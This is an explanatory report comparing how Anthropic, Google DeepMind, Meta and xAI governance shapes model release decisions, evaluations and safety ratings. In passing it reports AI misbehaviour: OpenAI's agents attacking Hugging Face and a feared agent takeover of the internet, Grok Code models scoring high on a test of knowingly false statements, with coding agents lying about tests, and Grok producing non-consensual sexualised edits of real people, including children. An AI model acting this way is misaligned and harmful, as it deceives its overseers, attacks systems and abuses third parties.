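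Anthropic released a model similar to Mythos to everyone at most ten weeks after announcing Mythos, and has kept the version with fewer restrictions from the public ever since. The delay in general access to this class of model was therefore shorter than the several months for which Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, credited the trust and founders with holding Mythos back. When Anthropic updated both models on 9 November, it again limited Mythos to vetted organisations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary that relays news reports.

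Amodei has presented keeping Mythos from the public as a sacrifice. According to a Reuters report cited by Freedom Bunker, he claimed that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Rivals gained time to catch up in the market, but Anthropic could keep using its models for research.

The restriction also did not stop Anthropic from growing. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though Fable 5 was on sale for at most the last 22 days of June. Anthropic might have earned more by releasing Mythos in April, or it might have lacked the chips to serve the extra demand.

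This makes it hard to argue that commercial pressure forced a wider release after ten weeks. A company under severe commercial pressure would have been more likely to release the original Mythos with weak safeguards. Anthropic added safeguards first, as a normal safety process should, and used a restricted release to earn some revenue from the model in the meantime.

There is some reason to doubt that those safeguards were good enough. In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The filters may already have been too weak in June. But the newer models may have needed better filters because they were more dangerous, in which case the June decision could still have been sound.

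Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant release decisions based on Anthropic's risk assessments. No trustee vote is publicly known. As Gadinis observed, Anthropic waited when it felt it was ahead, which is when its policy commits it to delaying the most capable models. The case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a short, manageable delay when it feels ahead, but poor evidence of what it would do if a rival had already released a comparable model.

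### The Pentagon's demands

Anthropic had already agreed in November 2024 to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a defence contractor. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told NPR that this was hard to reconcile with the company's mission to benefit humanity, because the Pentagon uses Palantir's software to choose targets.

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, and talks broke down in February. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

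Anthropic has contested the designation in court, but in October it still warned in its prospectus that it might lose material revenue because of the government's actions in February.

Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the direct loss was small. The designation could do more damage by driving away commercial customers, particularly those that also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told investors that the government's attitude could affect its relations with customers and partners.

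Anthropic may also have benefited from its refusal in the Pentagon dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become more interested in a practice once candidates mention it. He does not cite the dispute as an example, but a company that competes for a few thousand skilled people can get some commercial value from a principled refusal.

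Even so, Anthropic's refusal to let a customer use a model for surveillance is stronger evidence of principle than the Mythos decision. Anthropic could end the Mythos delay whenever it liked, but it could not control how the government would punish it for the refusal, or for how long. The refusal also gave it no obvious advantage in the market for models.

#### Whether the trust made a difference

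Ofer Eldar of Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that corporate structure helps explain the refusal. In their view, Anthropic exists mainly to pursue a social mission, which its trust is meant to protect, so its directors cannot easily justify a controversial contract by the money it brings in. But OpenAI's directors can present a military contract as a way to fund the foundation's charitable work, such as disease research.

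The difference in incentives is real, but it only weakly explains what happened in February. The trust's directors did not yet have a majority on Anthropic's board, and nothing published shows that they insisted on the refusal. The founders had strong views about surveillance and weapons and enough influence to act on them. OpenAI's structure did not make it ignore the issue, since Eldar and Ørberg mention that it negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints.

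A conventional board could also have refused, because the contracts were a small part of the business. It would have found it harder to keep refusing if investors had objected to the wider dispute with the government. Anthropic's structure may therefore have helped its leaders keep to their decision without causing it.

#### The export restrictions

In June the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored access, Reuters reports.

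Anthropic was following an order, so it does not deserve credit for caution here. It chose how to comply, though, and shutting out every customer was the safest course legally. Access to a closed model can end quickly, as it did here, when Fable 5 had been on general release for no more than three weeks. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, neither the company nor the department could have withdrawn them.

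The order complicates any comparison of sales before and after the release of Fable 5, because customers could not buy the model for part of that time.

### The September plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally badly behaved agents could take over much of the internet.

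Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently on their own and researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

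His plan had three parts:

- Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* explains that the second, an agreement among rivals to slow down, may conflict with competition law unless governments help, because it may look much like a cartel.

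Embedded evaluators would make the other steps easier by letting companies check on one another. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's hope that the evaluators could verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. According to 24 Chasa, he also wanted the evaluators to publish their main findings on risks, incidents and the access they received, without giving the company editorial control.

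#### How rivals and staff responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself. On independent evaluators, he promised that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That approach would limit customers' access but leave the companies free to use ever more capable models themselves.

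Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

Staff were already pressing for more caution. Amodei's central phrase, "pacing the frontier", is also the name of the petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and his essay linked to a website of that name. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier that week, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon and said the industry was "underinvesting in safety". Amodei may have reached his view independently, but he also had a practical reason to reassure staff he wanted to keep.

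In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. A common limit could help the leader keep its position. Amodei partly answers this objection in a later essay, where he calls for legislation and says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

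#### The White House accord

The first joint agreement after the essay was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other leading companies signed with Trump in late September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei said the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

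The accord gives the companies a common standard, which could make it easier for each of them to be cautious. But nobody can legally enforce the accord, so it does not impose the common minimum that made both teams safer in the race model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei went further in November by calling for mandatory tests and for risk assessments of models that companies use only internally.

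#### What the evaluators received

Anthropic began to allow outside evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. Some of METR's findings were unwelcome, including that Anthropic had understated its acceleration in a public report.

That is more than outsiders had before, but less than Amodei offered in September. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can see secret evidence but not publish it may still influence the company's staff, but the public has to take the evaluator's word that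 the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Slowing down alone

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced measures that went beyond the September commitment. The details below come from Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, The Straits Times and Freedom Bunker.

| Measure | What it restricts | What can continue |
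|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for the next frontier model: moved from November to January or later | Smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models until misuse classifiers improve | Sales of all existing models, including Fable 5.2 |
| Internal limit | Full internal use of one frontier model, until Anthropic has tested it more | Partial use of that model |
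| Waiting period | Research on future models' capabilities with a new frontier model, for its first 14 days | Safety research with the new model, and capabilities research with older ones |

Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, after dozens had already moved.

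The waiting period is the most unusual of these measures. It has little effect now but would matter more if AI greatly shortened the time needed to build each model. If building a model takes 60 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 23%, to 74 days. If AI cut the building time to seven days, the same wait would make each cycle three times as long. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 60-day wait, even a model that took a week to build could not contribute to its successor for more than two months.

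#### The cost to Anthropic

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News quotes him calling the delays in launching models "costly". METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about twelve. The delay will lose Anthropic less progress than that, because smaller projects continue and the researchers can still use existing models.

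One sceptic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot rule that out, since a company that needs more time for technical reasons can also use the time to improve security. The transfer of more than 100 employees is harder to explain this way, because a company that was only behind schedule would be more likely to keep its best engineers on the model.

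The announcement should not have entirely surprised investors who bought shares in November. Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, though it described the purpose more narrowly as protection against the theft of model weights.

Investors did not punish the company for the wider set of measures. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, after falling below their initial price the previous week. Other news may have moved the price, and some investors may have liked the idea of laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. One day's trading cannot show that caution is profitable, but it does show that a chief executive can announce a delay soon after a listing without causing the collapse in share price that managers might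 fear.

Anthropic also continued to release models after calling for a slowdown. It launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her distinction is consistent with Amodei's definition, but customers had seen little sign of a slower pace by the time he announced the release pause.

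### The prospectus and the promise not to bend

At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required and would not bend to business pressure. He did not make this promise conditional on what competitors did.

After reading Anthropic's prospectus closely, thezvi concluded that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but considered the rest of its pacing plan worthwhile only if the whole industry took part. The writer also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, or "close the loop", and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

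The two positions are compatible as long as Anthropic is confident that its models are safe, because it can then move at the industry's pace and still keep Amodei's promise. They conflict if Anthropic is not confident and a rival is about to overtake it. Amodei's statement would then require the company to wait, but its published policy promises a delay only while it has a significant lead or when its competitors are also being careful. The prospectus also warns investors that falling behind would be disastrous for the business.

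Self-improvement raises a similar tension. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic can oppose that and still use AI for most of its research without contradicting itself, but the difference between the two practices will shrink as its researchers do less of the work themselves.

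The prospectus probably understates how much Anthropic is willing to do alone. thezvi thinks it played down the company's readiness to pay for safety. In November, Anthropic adopted a waiting period and a release pause before any law or agreement required them, which supports that reading. The waiting period is 14 days, still less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei thinks the law should impose on everyone.

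January will be a harder test. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. Anthropic's written policy would not require it to extend the delay if its rivals kept going.

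## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as comparisons

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are meant to be mission guardians, bodies without a profit stake that can override investors for the sake of a mission. Google, Meta and xAI have no such body. If these three hold models back about as readily as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the guardians deserve less credit for their companies' restraint. The comparison is rough because the companies also differ in wealth, products and leadership.

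### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. They suggested a partial spin-off or a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

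An internal review board can catch mistakes, but its members work for the company whose plans they review. Alphabet could end the talks on DeepMind's independence by refusing, because it owned DeepMind outright. OpenAI's investors had no such power in 2023 and got their way only because staff threatened to leave. Independence might still have achieved little, because DeepMind would have needed Google's money and chips, much as OpenAI needed Microsoft's.

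DeepMind is now the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis still runs it. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes one possible consequence of DeepMind's lack of independence. By its account, Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Alex Turner tried to prevent the agreement, failed and resigned.

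Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in a similar way, but probably because of its founders rather than its trust, so the contrast is weak evidence that a mission guardian works. The clearer difference is that Anthropic's leaders had the final say over the company's contracts. Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, so he can object or resign, but Alphabet can overrule him. We can only guess whether he would have refused the contract as head of an independent company.

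According to the same commentary, Hassabis has since proposed a standards body within the US government to oversee every frontier developer. It would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". Within days the company had offered it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google's explanation, quoted in TIME, was that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". Google had not yet published any results from its safety tests.

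Google had promised to publish such results, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) recount in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish a report, including tests for dangerous capabilities, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models.

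Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already tested it and would publish the results when it launched the finished product. Despite the label, anyone could use the model free of charge from the first day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

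Google published a short summary, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 22 days after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, called the summary's safety information "meager", according to Fortune. On 28 April Google added 17 pages about particular tests, in which the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level.

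The public therefore waited 34 days to learn that Google considered the model safe enough. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, only after releasing it.

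Google's defence is partly right. By its own account it tested the model before releasing it, and the pledges, at least as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline for a report. The parliamentarians asked Google to adopt a timeline, which suggests that it had none. But a report that appears after millions of people have the model cannot help outsiders object to the release. Google had also made its duty to report depend on whether it chose to call a release experimental.

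Bankston blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Google's wish to reach more people as soon as possible fits that explanation, but a slow internal process for approving documents could also have caused the delay.

The best reason not to blame Google's ownership is that OpenAI did much the same while the nonprofit still controlled it. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's summary. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing on it by late August. These are only a few releases, but the nonprofit's control made no visible difference to OpenAI's safety reporting.

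Google faced a similar dispute in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said the update had passed further safety tests.

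The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which would mean that customers had used a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. At first, only members of its Fairwind Program could use it. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes them as governments and trusted partners that need Google's most advanced cybersecurity tools. Google also joined a voluntary process that gives the US government access to powerful models before their release.

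Google gave its new model, Argon, to defenders first. In a post quoted by BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach." Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, which earlier frontier models had missed. An attacker could use the same ability to steal patients' records. The early access gave defenders some time to find and fix such flaws before attackers could use Argon to look for them.

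On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The restriction had lasted 13 days. Google had said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, but it is unclear what the company changed in that time.

Google kept part of the restriction. Vetted defenders get a version of Argon with specialised cybersecurity abilities, and Google said it would admit hundreds of new organisations to the programme, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. Everyone else gets a model trained to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

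OpenAI and Anthropic had already divided access in the same way. Anthropic took up to ten weeks to follow the restricted Mythos with Fable 5, which anyone could use. OpenAI began releasing a limited version of Astra two days after it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. Google, which has no mission guardian, falls between the two at 13 days. The number of days is a crude measure, though, because Anthropic acted first and had to work out safeguards that Google could partly copy.

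Google may have restricted Argon because its leaders feared misuse, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had given them good reason. Google would also have looked reckless releasing such a model to everyone at once when its two main rivals had not. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* points out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had signed the White House accord the day before the announcement. The accord is unlikely to have caused the restriction, since Google could hardly have organised a programme for vetted users overnight, but breaking with its spirit a day later would have been embarrassing.

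Announcing Argon early also had a commercial advantage. Google could show customers what was coming while it finished its safeguards, and some may have put off signing with a rival. On the day of the announcement, Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would next offer the model to subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan.

### Whether a rich parent feels less pressure

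Google can afford to wait much more easily than Anthropic can. A three-month delay might have cost Anthropic $3.5 billion, about 5% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The same loss would have been less than 1% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, which passed $400 billion and came mostly from advertising. Google also skipped its planned launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro and moved straight to Argon, which would have been harder for a company that depended on selling models.

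But Alphabet's other income also gives it a reason to release models, because people who ask ChatGPT their questions search Google less. If Google holds a model back, it risks losing search users as well as sales of the model. It can also release a model on a scale that few rivals can match. It offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people within days, and Argon became available in Google's search engine on the day of its wider release.

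A rich parent company can also pay for low prices. Google charged developers $2 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $10 per million output tokens for Argon, and said both prices would double after 30 November. Engadget reports that at the introductory prices, Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of benchmarks at 60% of the cost per task. At the full prices, the same tasks would cost 20% more than on Astra. Google was therefore using a temporary discount to win customers. The discount also widened access to a model that Google had considered too dangerous for general release two weeks earlier.

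Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still had to wait. This probably had little to do with safety, since a $20 monthly subscription would not deter a serious attacker. Requiring one does limit how much computing power Google has to give away.

On this evidence, Alphabet's wealth makes Google more able to wait but not noticeably more willing. Competitors can still put pressure on a company that does not need the money. The News International described Argon's release as an attempt to recover ground from OpenAI and Anthropic after months of upheaval in DeepMind's leadership.

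A parent company's other businesses can also give it a reason to restrict access. DeepMind kept AlphaFold 3's code private at first, while its sister company was using the model to look for drugs. A parent with many interests pushes for the level of access that serves them best, which may or may not be the safest.

### Meta under one founder

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns only a small part of the company but controls a majority of the votes, because he holds special shares with ten votes each. Other shareholders cannot force him to release a model or stop him from releasing one. His majority also let Meta resist years of shareholder campaigns over children's safety.

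From 2023 Meta let people download most of its Llama models. Scientists welcomed this, and Zuckerberg gave strategic reasons for it in an open letter in July 2024. Meta did not make money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. If outside developers built on Llama, Meta could use their improvements. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend in the same way on another company's closed AI.

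Those reasons apply only while Meta has little to gain from keeping a model to itself. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI may stop wanting to share the results with its competitors, particularly if its model is better than theirs. Publishing also becomes riskier as models become more capable. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

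In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, and in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg was in charge throughout, with the same voting majority, and Meta remained an ordinary corporation. Its legal form therefore cannot explain why access narrowed in April and widened again in August.

The form does help explain how easily Meta changed course. At OpenAI, a chief executive who wanted to publish a frontier model's weights might have to persuade the safety committee, whereas nobody at Meta can overrule Zuckerberg. A leader with that much control can adopt or drop a cautious policy equally quickly. Zuckerberg can still publish Muse Spark if he regrets keeping it closed, but he cannot take back Muse Glimmer if he regrets publishing it.

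In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta, too, had held back a model, one of its Muse models, because of concerns about safety and security. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down days earlier, and Zuckerberg suggested that a common slowdown was unnecessary. The delay supported his argument that companies can be trusted to hold back models on their own, so he had a reason to present it in the best light. A security problem can also be a commercial one, because customers do not want a model that hackers can turn against them.

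If Zuckerberg's explanation is accurate, he chose to wait while having full control of his company, and no trust or outside committee had to insist. Kolter's testimony about the two delays at OpenAI is stronger evidence because he gave it under oath. But neither account shows how long each company waited or what it would have done otherwise.

### xAI's changes of legal status

xAI began as an ordinary company. Nevada's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), records that X.AI Corp. filed its articles as a for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023. A month later Musk's company became a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

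Nevada law required xAI, as a benefit corporation, to have an outsider assess its progress towards that purpose every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The Future of Life Institute adds that companies may leave financial and proprietary information out of the copy they file with the state.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. In November 2024 it joined Musk's suit against OpenAI and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again in May 2025. The change became public on 25 August 2025, about 15 months after xAI had made it, when CNBC and the legal advocacy group LASST reported it. xAI had therefore claimed a public purpose that it no longer had, while its founder accused OpenAI of abandoning one.

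The wrong description could have been a lawyer's mistake. Either way, benefit corporation status is a limited safeguard, because a controlling owner can remove it and the people it is supposed to benefit may not find out for more than a year. OpenAI cannot change its mission as quietly, because it needs the foundation's approval and the foundation has to notify California's attorney general in advance.

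In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has since listed its shares. Musk controls SpaceX too, so public shareholders have a financial interest in xAI but little power over its releases. SpaceX also earns income from renting computing power to Anthropic. This should make SpaceX less dependent on the success of xAI's chatbot, Grok, but there is no clear sign that it has made xAI more cautious.

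### Grok Code and Grok's image editing

xAI published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline that it had set itself. Gallagher describes one unusually clear rule in it. The company would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether an AI system knowingly makes false statements. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

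xAI's justification was that the rule did not apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a system that acts on its own than in a chatbot, and this seems right. If a coding agent lies about having run a test, an engineer may install faulty software. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. It may have made that model more honest because of the rule, but a score just under the limit could also mean that it had aimed for the number.

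xAI had given up its benefit status more than a year before it released Grok Code. The status would probably not have prevented the release anyway, because directors of a benefit corporation only have to weigh the public's interests against others. Someone independent with the power to enforce the rule might have made a difference, and xAI had nobody in that position under either legal form.

The consequences were much more serious when xAI widened access to image editing. In late December 2025, it let users of Musk's social network X ask Grok to alter pictures that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in revealing clothes without their consent, and some of the pictures showed children. Grok often generated the altered pictures and posted them publicly.

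In early January the company limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. Payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some abuse, but the British government objected that the limit turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

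Musk had accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, so he probably would not have accepted the restriction so soon without outside pressure. Public anger and the risk of losing advertisers may also have contributed. The company took about three weeks to impose a limit it could have set before launch, when ordinary testing would have shown how people might misuse the feature.

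The regulators could act fast because the harm was visible, the victims were identifiable and several countries already had laws against such images. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, whereas California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice. No regulator is known to have punished xAI for releasing Grok Code despite the company's own rule.

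### The three companies compared

All three companies have restricted a model or a feature without a mission guardian, though for different reasons.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls it | Restraint observed | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed corporation | Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | Kept Argon from the public for 13 days and its specialised cyber version for vetted users | Fear of misuse, and the example of Anthropic and OpenAI |
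| Meta | Listed corporation | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Kept Muse Spark closed and delayed a later Muse model | Zuckerberg's view of Meta's strategy and of the risks |
| xAI | Benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024, now part of the listed company SpaceX | Musk | Limited Grok's image editing about three weeks after launch | Pressure from governments and regulators |

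## Evidence on whether ownership or leadership changes conduct

Google, Meta and xAI have shown restraint without a mission guardian, but having one might still make caution more common. Three teams have rated AI companies in enough detail to look for this effect, although they mostly rated documents rather than conduct.

### Three ratings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade nine companies in six areas. Some indicators, such as how a company responded to major incidents, measure conduct fairly directly, but many others depend on what companies publish or tell the institute in a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

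*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It assessed only what the companies promised, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks. The Anthropic policy it scored dates from May 2025, before the company dropped its promise to pause.

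In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept promises they made in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point only where the company itself had published proof by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

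With this method, a company that kept a promise quietly scored nothing. On protecting model weights from theft, for example, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%, but a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not fit the companies' individual scores.)

| Company | Mission guardian | Future of Life Institute: overall score out of 4.3 | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Wang and colleagues: White House promises |
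|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google | None | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | None | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | None | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Not among the 16 |

These scores are at best a rough guide to release decisions. None of the teams measured how long a company held back a model, or what a rival would have done with the same model. A company can also change its documents to suit its releases. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published the next month, left them out.

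Rankings also depend on the method. Meta's framework scored one point higher than Google's, partly because Meta described possible threats more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, which rated a wider range of conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

### Corporate form and the scores

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three ratings, as we would expect if mission guardians make companies more careful. But their lead over Google is sometimes small. In the White House study, OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, Anthropic 24 and Google 23.

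The Future of Life Institute also gives companies credit for corporate structure itself. "Company structure and mandate" is one of the four indicators in its governance area, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B in that area and Google a C-. Part of that difference may be credit for having a trust, which is not evidence of whether the trust changes anything.

Scores also vary widely among companies without a guardian. Google's overall score in the index is only 0.27 below OpenAI's, while xAI's is 1.36 below Google's. The factors that separate Google from xAI therefore affect these scores more than those that separate Google from OpenAI.

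With so few companies, luck is a serious possibility. If corporate form made no difference and the five companies in the table finished in random order, the two with guardians would still come first and second one time in ten. Adding the other four companies in the index lowers the odds to one in 36, but three of those are Chinese and one is French, so they also face different laws and markets. The three ratings are also not independent tests, because they draw on many of the same documents.

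Ruling out luck would still leave several explanations. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people who worry about dangerous AI are more likely both to set up an unusual structure and to write detailed safety policies. Such companies attract staff who share those worries. Both companies also sell their models to businesses, which want evidence of safety, and journalists and officials examine both closely because they are so prominent.

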